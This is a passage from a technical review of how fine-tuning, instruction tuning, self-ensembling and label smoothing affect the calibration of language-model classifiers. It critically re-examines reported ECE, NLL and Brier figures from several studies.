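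### What negative log-likelihood shows

NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily and does not depend on the doubtful ECE calculation. Li and colleagues also report entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the labels, so lower entropy means more confidence. The table compares in-context learning with fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples.

| Dataset | Score | NLL | Entropy |
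|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.2 → 95.6 | 0.135 → 0.271 | 0.056 → 0.015 |
| SST-5 | 37.6 → 47.1 | 1.226 → 2.339 | 0.152 → 0.049 |
| NLU++ | 40.1 → 80.8 | 0.214 → 0.084 | 0.142 → 0.002 |
| Manifestos | 13.0 → 37.6 | 3.942 → 2.026 | 0.101 → 0.145 |

On SST-2, NLL doubled from 0.135 with in-context learning to 0.271 after fine-tuning, though the labels were no less accurate. A model that gave every label the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated. Its NLL would be 0.19 at the accuracy of in-context learning and 0.18 at the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. In-context learning had a lower NLL than this baseline, so its probabilities helped show which labels were more likely to be correct. The fine-tuned model had a higher NLL than the baseline, which with two labels is possible only if its probabilities are miscalibrated. Since fine-tuning also lowered entropy,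 the model must be overconfident.

Fine-tuning does almost all of its damage on the texts the model misclassifies. If these texts account for all of the NLL, the model typically gave their true labels a probability of about 6% with in-context learning and about 0.2% after fine-tuning. Someone who checked only the doubtful cases by hand would now miss many of these errors, because the model no longer assigns them low confidence.

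SST-5 is the more striking case because fine-tuning gave better labels than in-context learning but worse probabilities. The fine-tuned model scored nearly ten points higher on its labels, but its NLL was 2.339, compared with 1.226 for in-context learning. Giving each of the five labels a probability of 20% regardless of the text would yield an NLL of 1.61, well below the fine-tuned model's.

On Manifestos, by contrast, fine-tuning nearly halved the NLL and made the model slightly less confident. Before fine-tuning, the model was confident and usually wrong, and its NLL of 3.942 was as bad as spreading the probability evenly over 51 labels. On NLU++, confidence rose sharply but NLL fell, so the better predictions justified at least most of the extra confidence. Entropy alone can't distinguish NLU++ from SST-2, because it fell on both.

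The size of the entropy figures is also hard to interpret. If the 0.152 on SST-5 is an ordinary entropy in natural logarithms, the model's average confidence would have to be at least 0.89. A model that scored 38% would then have an ECE far above the reported 0.183. Either the entropies are on some other scale or this ECE is wrong too. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, and the argument about overconfidence depends only on the direction.

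The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. With 50 labelled texts, fine-tuning made Flan-T5-large overconfident on two sentiment datasets, although it also improved the predicted labels on one of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning can lead to miscalibration. The claim that every method was miscalibrated on nearly every dataset depends on ECE and has much weaker support. Judging by the NLL, in-context learning produced rather good probabilities on SST-2.

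### Datasets the model had already seen

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to which tasks Flan-T5 was trained on during instruction tuning. Its developers published the training mixture, unlike the makers of most commercial models. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists RTE and ANLI among the datasets in the mixture, which also contains the original FLAN data, including SST-2. "Seen" here means that the model was trained on examples of the task, though not necessarily on the test texts.

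Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 50 examples raised NLL and lowered entropy on SST-2 and RTE without substantially improving performance. It brought large gains on NLU++, Manifestos and Hate Speech, where the model had more to learn. With batch calibration, which subtracts a model's average preference for each label, in-context learning matched or beat fine-tuning on the datasets the team regards as seen in training, but remained well behind on the unseen ones. The model seems to have already learned the seen tasks, and part of its apparent weakness on them came from label bias.

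They therefore recommend putting examples in the prompt and correcting the scores when the dataset is familiar, and fine-tuning when it is not. A shop's own messages are almost certainly unfamiliar, so the shop should fine-tune. This is reasonable advice about accuracy, and it fits Pecher and colleagues' finding that a few labelled texts help a lot when fine-tuning a model that is already instruction-tuned.

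The distinction between seen and unseen datasets is a less reliable guide to calibration. Fine-tuning raised NLL on SST-2 and RTE but lowered it on ANLI, though the model had seen all three. On Hate Speech, which it had not seen, NLL rose even though the score went up by 19 points. The ECE results on that dataset are inconclusive. After fine-tuning, ECE was lower than with in-context learning when the training prompts contained examples (0.193) and higher when they didn't (0.354), and the lower figure varied by 0.113 between runs.

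SST-5 is hard to class as seen or unseen. It contains the same kind of film comments as SST-2, from the same source, but graded in five steps instead of two, so the model had already been trained on very similar texts with coarser labels. Li and colleagues seem to count it as unseen. They report that adding examples to fine-tuning gained 1.23 points on average across unseen datasets, and their table gives that average only if SST-5 is included. With SST-5 counted as unseen, NLL rose on two of the three seen datasets and two of the four unseen ones. These results show little sign of a link between prior training on a dataset and a rise in NLL, though seven datasets are too few to establish a rule.

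It is also unclear what the broad instruction tuning contributed. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned both T5 and Flan-T5 on single tasks and found that Flan-T5 learned faster and performed better in the end, both on tasks from its instruction-tuning data and on new ones. When a task had little training data, Flan-T5 sometimes did better with no further training than T5 did after fine-tuning. But they measured only performance, and Li and colleagues measured calibration without comparing Flan-T5 with the T5 model it came from. The overconfidence on SST-2 and SST-5 is therefore an effect of fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on one task, and fine-tuning plain T5 might have produced more or less of it.

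### Combining answers to several prompts

To reduce overconfidence, Li and colleagues tried self-ensembling, which combines one model's answers to several versions of the same input. The versions differ either in the wording of the prompt or in the choice and order of the labelled examples. An ordinary ensemble combines several separately trained models, which takes a lot of compute.

The team compared three ways of combining them. Suppose that three wordings of a prompt give these probabilities for a customer's message:

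| | Complaint | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Second wording | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Third wording | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mean probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Maximum probability, rescaled | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The majority vote and the mean work as they did across prompt formats in the experiments by Seleznyov and colleagues, with the winning label's share of the votes as the majority vote's confidence. The maximum method takes the highest probability each label received under any wording, here 0.98 and 0.70, and in this illustration divides both by their sum. All three methods choose "complaint", but with much less confidence than the first wording alone. Self-ensembling thus uses instability as a sign of uncertainty. A message whose label depends on the wording is probably borderline, and the combined probability reflects that, while a single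 prompt's probability may not.

Li and colleagues recommend the maximum. It responds most strongly to disagreement, because one confident answer for a different label is enough to lower the result. If the third wording had agreed, with 0.95 for "complaint", the result would have been 0.91. With two labels, the rescaled maximum is never more confident than the most confident single answer. This helps an overconfident model but would make an underconfident one worse.

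The paper reports that self-ensembling improved calibration by 43% on average without harming performance. This is the fall in average ECE from 0.295 to 0.168 on SST-5, Manifestos and Hate Speech. The average excludes SST-2 and RTE, so their impossible figures don't affect it directly, but a fault in the ECE calculation could also affect the three datasets it includes.

The average also uses the best variant of self-ensembling for each combination of dataset and method. Someone who must choose a variant in advance should expect a smaller improvement. The claim about performance has a similar weakness. The comparison pairs the best F1 with the best ECE even where they come from different variants, so it doesn't show that any one variant achieves both. An ECE of 0.168, if correct, would still mean confidence differed from accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average.

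The direction of the effect is nevertheless believable, since combining conflicting answers lowers confidence almost by construction, and the model was overconfident on at least SST-5 after fine-tuning. Like voting across formats, the method requires extra computation. The example command that Li and colleagues supply with their code uses 20 variants, so a shop would have to run the model 20 times on every message.

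## Confidence before and after instruction tuning

The Flan-T5 experiments did not show whether instruction tuning itself makes a model overconfident. Two studies from June and July 2026 tested this by comparing base models with their instruct versions on the same texts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found worse calibration in all six of their instruct models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) found worse calibration in five of eight pairs and better calibration in three, and did not find that instruction tuning generally worsens calibration.

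Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, and tuning raised its calibration error in one and lowered it in the other, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. How the researchers measured confidence probably matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of four letters, while Ganesh and colleagues took the probability of a label that the model wrote out in full.

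### GPT-4 and LLaMA in 2023

The view that tuning harms calibration goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later stages of training made it less so. Researchers still cite this result as standard evidence. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses it to support the general claim that instruction tuning and preference training hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers couldn't measure the effect of each training stage separately.

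In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs on either the Alpaca data, which a GPT model generated, or OpenAssistant conversations, which volunteers wrote. After each epoch, they tested how well the model predicted a token of ordinary text, the start of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answers to MMLU questions. Tuning generally raised ECE, and further epochs tended to raise it more. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so most of the added calibration error must have come from changes in the model's confidence. Calibration worsened more with the Alpaca data than with the OpenAssistant conversations.

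A small amount of tuning can improve calibration even on multiple-choice questions. In an exception to the other MMLU results, the OpenAssistant model and an Alpaca model trained with LoRA were both better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the OpenAssistant model at first gained from learning to follow instructions. Its ECE then rose quickly in later passes, while further passes with LoRA often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

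Zhu and colleagues also added a stage of preference training, which did no significant further damage. This training was lighter than what developers do, because GPT-4 rather than people ranked the answers and LoRA limited how far the model could change.

### Six pairs on multiple-choice questions

An instruct model normally receives its prompt in a chat template, a set of markers that divide the text into user and assistant turns. Base models have no such template. Most comparisons therefore change two things at once, the model's weights and the format of the prompt. To separate them, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three set-ups on MMLU:

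1. the base model with a plain prompt;
2. the instruct model with the same plain prompt;
3. the instruct model with its chat template.

The difference between the first two is the effect of tuning, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the template. The second comparison doesn't fully isolate the template because the opening words of the prompt also change slightly. In this first experiment, confidence was the probability of the letter A, B, C or D.

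| Model | Accuracy, base → instruct, plain prompt (%) | ECE, base | ECE, instruct, plain prompt | ECE, instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 68.8 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 78.6 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 82.1 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 57.0 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
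| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.4 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027, so tuning accounts for about five sixths of the increase in ECE. The Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.217 with tuning, and to 0.232 with the template.

The increase in ECE varied widely around the average. It was only 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B but 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B, and without Gemma 3 4B the average increase would be 0.093. ECE rose for all six models, but someone choosing a model should look up its individual figure.

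Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe this ECE as covering all four answer options, but their figures fit only the top-label version. With its template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly. If it had put all its probability on one letter every time, the top-label ECE would be 0.42 and the ECE over all four options only 0.21. The reported ECE is 0.421. The Brier score of 0.416 is also too high to be an average over four options at that accuracy. The model evidently gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, including the 42% that were wrong.

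In each family, the larger model had the smaller increase in ECE. Much of this comes from the larger models making fewer mistakes, because overconfidence alone can't push top-label ECE above the share of wrong answers. With the plain prompt, both Gemma models reached nearly 90% of that limit. The Qwen models reached 79% and 63%, and both Llama models stayed below 40%. Relative to this limit, the developer's training recipe seems to matter more than the number of parameters, though three families are too few to be sure.

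### Asking the model how sure it is

Token probabilities might be the wrong measure of an instruct model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that instruct models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in the reply. They therefore repeated the comparison using P(True), stated percentages and their seven-step verbal scale.

For every question, they proposed each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. Three quarters of the proposed answers were therefore wrong, so a calibrated model would have an average confidence of 25%. The table shows ECE averaged over the six models. In the third column, the proposed answer appears in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and in the last column it appears in the user's turn.

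| Measure of confidence | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Template, answer in assistant's turn | Template, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

With the plain prompt, every instruct model was worse calibrated than its base model on every measure, a total of 18 comparisons. This is good evidence that the loss of calibration isn't limited to the letter probabilities. The template had a less consistent effect. With P(True), for instance, it lowered ECE in three models and raised it in the other three.

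The stated percentages were poor even in the base models, and the instruct models' answers also contradicted each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. With the answer in the assistant's turn, they added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure. At 315%, the average confidence per option is 79%, but only 25% of the options are correct, so the ECE is at least 0.54. A shop that asked such a model separately whether a message was a complaint, a question or praise might get a confident yes all three times.

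These results don't refute the finding by Tian and colleagues, because the two sets of figures are not comparable. The ECE from letter probabilities covers only the option with the highest probability, which was usually right, whereas the stated confidences cover all four options, most of them wrong.

### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's turn

The instruct models gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own, which is why the last two columns of the table differ. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with the verbal scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They also found it in GPT-5.2, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. It also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, with average differences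 of about 8 to 20 points.

The direction is surprising because language models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which should have made the model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly treats an answer it has given as one it had reason to give.

However, the model did not choose most of these answers itself. The experimenters placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen, so the experiment measures the effect of where an answer appears in the conversation. The question about confidence also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain some of the difference.

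Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence. With the verbal scale, this brought average ECE below that of the base models. With P(True), it closed about half the gap to the base models. But the models were far too confident and three quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that reduced confidence would lower ECE. A constant confidence of 25% for every option would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188. With the answer in the user's turn, P(True) averaged a Brier score of 0.208, which is worse than the constant. The verbal scale averaged 0.181, largely because the two Qwen models scored about 0.06.

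A shop that wants to send doubtful messages to an employee needs confidence to be higher for correct labels than for incorrect ones. In these experiments, confidence in correct and incorrect labels generally overlapped a great deal, and moving the answer to another turn of the conversation may not separate them.

### Eight pairs on intent classification

Ganesh and colleagues studied a task much closer to sorting customer messages. They tested 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on short requests to voice assistants, banks and online shops. They gave each model a list of permitted intents and told it to reply with the label only. Each model answered at temperature 0, and a program checked the answer against the correct label.

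Instruction tuning improved the average score over eight datasets by 0.012 to 0.095 in all six pairs of base and instruct models that Ganesh and colleagues counted as comparable. Their full ranking contains a seventh such pair, which also improved. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.632 and outperformed every base model with 7 billion parameters.

They measured calibration on only one dataset, MASSIVE, which contains requests to a voice assistant with 60 possible intents, such as "alarm query". They chose it because its labels are short. The table compares base and instruct versions.

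| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.234 → 0.342 | 0.074 → 0.124 | 0.148 → 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.496 → 0.580 | 0.098 → 0.207 | 0.189 → 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.622 → 0.650 | 0.220 → 0.085 | 0.228 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.694 → 0.624 | 0.173 → 0.066 | 0.153 → 0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.158 → 0.296 | 0.157 → 0.179 | 0.153 → 0.218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.604 → 0.438 | 0.380 → 0.448 | 0.324 → 0.370 |
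| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.688 → 0.642 | 0.396 → 0.329 | 0.316 → 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.650 → 0.622 | 0.171 → 0.249 | 0.188 → 0.251 |

The changes in ECE almost cancel out, with an average of 0.209 before tuning and 0.211 after. The Brier score gives a less favourable picture, because it worsened in six of the eight pairs. Qwen2.5-7B shows how the two measures can part. Its ECE fell by more than half, but accuracy on this dataset fell by seven points, and the Brier score got slightly worse. Tuning also lowered accuracy on MASSIVE in three other pairs, despite the gains over all eight datasets. (For the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper gives an accuracy of 0.469 elsewhere, so that row is less certain than the rest.)

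The sample is the first 500 texts in the test set. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its confidences evenly over the ten bins, its measured ECE on 500 texts would still be about 0.045. The 0.022 increase for Llama-3.2-1B could therefore easily be noise, but the 0.135 fall for Qwen2.5-3B is too large to be noise.

### The probability of one exact string

The more serious problem is how Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence. They multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote, which, as they acknowledge, gives longer labels lower confidence.

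Differences in form also make a model look less confident than it is. Before checking an answer, the program removed capitals, articles and punctuation, so "Alarm query." and "alarm query" both counted as correct. But the measured confidence was the probability of only the version that the model wrote. If the model would write "alarm query" with a probability of 0.50 and "Alarm query." with 0.35, it has a probability of 0.85 of giving this label, but the measured confidence is 0.50.

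The Llama-3.1-8B base model got 31.2% of the texts wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.312 of its ECE of 0.396. Underconfidence must account for the rest, which is at least 0.084. By the same calculation, one of the instruct models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was also underconfident on some texts, since its ECE was 0.335 and only 28.2% of its labels were wrong.

If a base model starts out underconfident, tuning can improve its ECE by raising its confidence. As a hypothetical example, if the Qwen2.5-3B base model had an average confidence of 0.40 and the instruct version 0.57, with accuracies of 0.62 and 0.65, ECE would fall from about 0.22 to 0.08, close to the reported figures. On a multiple-choice test, where the base model starts out well calibrated, the same rise in confidence would produce overconfidence. The reported ECE figures are equally consistent with an overconfident base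 model that became less confident. Ganesh and colleagues do not report average confidence, which would show whether it rose or fell.

Exact scoring can also distort the results in the other direction. If a model confidently writes something that isn't a permitted label, it counts as confidently wrong. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct had the worst ECE of all 41 models, 0.768, with an accuracy of 6%. On three other intent datasets, its accuracy averaged 0.8%. One of these has only seven labels, so choosing randomly among the permitted labels would have done far better, and the model must usually have written something else. Its high ECE probably reflects the form of its answers more than misplaced certainty about users' intents.

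### The same models with opposite results

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested three of the same Qwen pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows their results, and the plain-prompt Llama result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, beside the MASSIVE results.

| Model | ECE on multiple-choice questions | ECE on MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|
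| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 → 0.33 | 0.098 → 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 → 0.47 | 0.220 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.173 → 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 → 0.118 | 0.396 → 0.329 |

All three pairs that improved on MASSIVE got worse on multiple-choice questions, and the difference is very large for Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. The averages in the two 2026 studies also differ mainly in the base models, which had an average ECE of 0.06 on MMLU and 0.21 on MASSIVE, while instruct models averaged about 0.2 on both. Any explanation of the disagreement has to account for why base models look so badly calibrated on MASSIVE.

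Across seven model pairs on MMLU-Pro, Hu and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.04 before tuning and 0.51 after, with little change in accuracy. On GPQA, the Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Such high confidence would raise ECE much less on an easy classification task than on these difficult questions.

Hu and colleagues also blended the weights of base and instruct models. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks, a blend weighted 90% toward the instruct model had about the same accuracy as the instruct model alone, but its ECE was 0.074 rather than 0.198. The prompts and scoring stayed the same, so the change in calibration must have come from the weights.

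### Task or scoring

Using a model for classification doesn't seem to protect it from overconfidence. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared Pythia-7B with Dolly-v2-7B, an instruction-tuned version of it, at classifying types of causal relation. ECE was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly. But the base model's better calibration was of little use, because the Pythia models performed poorly. They were calibrated mostly because their accuracy was close to chance and their confidence, at only 30–35%, was suitably low.

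Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, provide a better test of the answer format. They gave 15 pairs of models the same general-knowledge questions with four answer options and with none. The instruct models were significantly worse calibrated on many measures of uncertainty when they had options, but calibration improved on some measures after tuning when they had none. The subject matter was the same, so the format must have made the difference. The improvement is more surprising because accuracy on the open questions fell after tuning.

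However, many of these measures are not probabilities of being right. For example, Moore and colleagues calculated how widely a model spread its probability over possible next tokens, scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracted it from 1 to get confidence. Answers with a confidence of 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time, so part of the improvement may depend on the scale.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. They had the model answer each open-ended question 50 times at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. For example, if 20 replies read "complaint", 12 "Complaint." and 8 "It's a complaint", while the other 10 read "question", the confidence in "complaint" would be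 0.80, although the most common string makes up only 0.40 of the replies.

With this measure, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Instruct models were often overconfident. Free text alone therefore doesn't make base models badly calibrated, which suggests that the single-string measure is a main cause of the odd results on MASSIVE. The comparison isn't exact, because these were trivia and mathematics questions and the prompts contained five worked examples, which show a base model what form its answer should take. Ganesh and colleagues gave no examples.

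The exception was step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems, where base models became underconfident even when calibration was measured carefully. Their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a modest share of the 50 attempts.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the stages of tuning in one model family, Mistral 7B. The version trained only on instructions and answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version that also had preference training was significantly miscalibrated. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse with LLaMA, where instruction tuning harmed calibration and preference training added little further harm. Models labeled "instruct" are trained in very different ways, which may also explain why Llama and Gemma differ so much on MMLU.

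The evidence for overconfidence after tuning is therefore strong for multiple-choice questions and fairly strong for short open answers grouped by meaning, but still limited for classification with written labels. A direct test would rerun both versions of each model on MASSIVE, add up the probabilities of the acceptable spellings of each of the 60 labels, and report average confidence alongside ECE. A shop can run the same test on a few hundred of its own labelled messages if it can access the token probabilities.

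## Why instruction tuning raises confidence, and what label smoothing changes

Training a model on instructions and answers, without preference training, is enough to make it overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned several base models this way and removed much of the overconfidence with label smoothing, a small change to the training target. Both effects are easiest to understand from the loss, the number that training minimises.

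### Why the right answer keeps gaining probability

Tuning normally minimises cross-entropy. When the training data contain one correct answer, this is the NLL of that answer:

loss = −ln p

Suppose a question has four options and the model scores the right one *d* points above each of the others. The softmax then gives it the probability

p = eᵈ / (eᵈ + 3)

The model chooses the right option as soon as *d* is above 0, but the loss keeps falling as *d* grows. The loss's slope with respect to the right option's score is *p* − 1, which moves toward zero as *p* approaches 1 but never reaches it. Once the model has the right label, further training on this question only adds confidence.

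This can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining minimises the same loss and base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The loss's effect on confidence depends on how closely a model can fit its training data. If a message appeared 100 times, labelled "complaint" 80 times and "question" 20 times, the loss would be lowest when the model gave "complaint" a probability of 0.80, which is also the calibrated probability. But an instruction dataset usually gives one answer per prompt, and developers often train on it several times. A large model can learn to give nearly all these answers a probability close to 1, and it may then be just as confident about new texts, on which it makes more mistakes. This would explain why extra passes through the data tended to raise ECE in the LLaMA experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

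Cross-entropy can also lower confidence. If the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and training sharply reduces the model's confidence in its wrong choice. The effect on calibration therefore depends partly on how many training examples the model already gets right.

### The limit that smoothing sets

Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target away from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all *K* options:

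target for the correct answer = 1 − ε + ε/K

target for each other answer = ε/K

With four options and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets, so the best probability for the right answer is now 0.925. The best score gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two targets:

d = ln(0.925 / 0.025) = ln 37 ≈ 3.6

| Score gap | Probability of the right answer | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
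|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.711 | 0.341 | 0.491 |
| 3.61 | 0.925 | 0.078 | 0.349 |
| 6.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.457 |
| 10.00 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.750 |

With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct label's score and the other scores widens. Label smoothing gives a gap of 10 a higher loss than a gap of 2, so training narrows a gap that has grown too wide.

The limit of 0.925 does not depend on the model's accuracy. At that confidence, a model that is right 99% of the time would be underconfident, and one that is right 60% of the time would still be far too confident. Smoothing improves calibration only where confidence was too high.

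The four-option calculation is also a simplification, because Huang and colleagues smooth over the whole vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the target is 0.90 for the correct token and about 0.0000004 for every other token, including the three wrong letters. The best gap is then about 14.6. A model that reached this target would still give the right letter more than 99.999% of the four letters' combined probability, so smoothing can't be directly capping confidence among the options. It more likely helps because training stops pushing up the correct token's score once its probability reaches 0.90.

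### Three models and three instruction datasets

Huang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B on each of three instruction datasets: Alpaca, the Tulu 3 mixture and OpenHermes, a synthetic dataset for general-purpose assistants. They trained each combination with and without label smoothing (ε = 0.1). They tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions. All three tests are multiple-choice, so none of the results comes from text classification.

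The table shows MMLU results without smoothing, then with it.

| Instruction data | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 0.579 → 0.590 | 0.134 → 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama3-8B | 0.638 → 0.636 | 0.113 → 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 0.528 → 0.532 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral-7B | 0.600 → 0.603 | 0.096 → 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama3-8B | 0.651 → 0.646 | 0.050 → 0.012 |
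| Tulu 3 | Gemma2-2B | 0.533 → 0.531 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 0.602 → 0.602 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama3-8B | 0.654 → 0.646 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 0.541 → 0.542 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Label smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and test. (The HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca tuning are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.) Accuracy rose in 12 combinations and fell in 13, and no fall was larger than one percentage point. Gemma2-2B benefited most. After ordinary tuning on the Tulu 3 data, it answered 53% of the MMLU questions correctly, but its average confidence was roughly 87%. Smoothing removed nearly all of that excess confidence.

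The 2025 paper shows the base models' calibration only in diagrams, but Huang and colleagues' 2026 multilingual study reports numbers for English, using nearly the same models and the same instruction data. The base models had an ECE of 0.020 to 0.032. Ordinary tuning raised it to 0.174 to 0.311 for Gemma2-2B, 0.071 to 0.234 for Mistral-7B and 0.074 to 0.135 for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. Accuracy changed by between −3 and +7 points. Most comparisons of released models include the effects of preference training, but these models had none, so the supervised stage must have caused the increase in ECE.

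The most memory-efficient way of computing the ordinary loss doesn't support label smoothing, because smoothing needs the score of every token in the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that does, which uses 1,164 megabytes of memory for one batch, compared with 28,000 for a standard implementation.

### Feature diversity and model size

Huang and colleagues explain the loss of calibration differently. They start from a theorem that Oh and colleagues published in 2024 in work on vision-language models. It sets an upper limit on a model's calibration error on unfamiliar data, and one term of that limit is

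d / σₘᵢₙ

where *d* is here the number of features, the numbers in the model's hidden state, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. This value is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which would raise the limit.

The argument is weaker than the one from cross-entropy. A higher upper limit allows a larger error but doesn't imply one, and the theorem doesn't specify the error's direction, so it is equally consistent with underconfidence. Huang and colleagues' analysis of smoothing is more convincing. They prove that the penalty smoothing adds stays within a constant of the average distance between the highest score and the rest, so minimising the penalty draws the scores together.

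They also found that smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama model clearly more than the 3- and 1-billion-parameter versions. Their explanation is that small models with large vocabularies can't become very confident. A shorter hidden state limits how far apart the scores can be, and a larger vocabulary leaves more tokens to share the remaining probability. They derive a lower bound on the output's entropy. This bound rises with vocabulary size and falls exponentially with the square root of the hidden state's length.

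Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this explanation. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden state of only 2,304 numbers, yet it was the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on Gemma 2's scores. But a cap keeps scores closer together, which by their own reasoning should make high confidence harder to reach. The difference between the Llama sizes is useful to know, but its cause remains unclear.

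### Languages missing from the instruction data

In the multilingual study, Huang and colleagues tested whether tuning also affects languages missing from the instruction data. They used GlobalMMLU, which has the same four-option questions in 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. Both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, though the paper calls them classification tasks.

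The table shows ECE on GlobalMMLU, averaged over the languages. For each dataset, the first figure is for ordinary tuning and the second is for label smoothing of 0.1.

| Model | Base | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.242 → 0.170 | 0.185 → 0.043 | 0.317 → 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.192 → 0.159 | 0.066 → 0.046 | 0.053 → 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.162 → 0.131 | 0.073 → 0.038 | 0.071 → 0.032 |

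Instruction tuning can make a model more confident in a language without teaching it anything about that language. Yoruba is the clearest case, because the tuning data contain none of it. Tuning raised confidence in Yoruba but left accuracy unchanged, and label smoothing on the instruction data visibly reduced the excess confidence.

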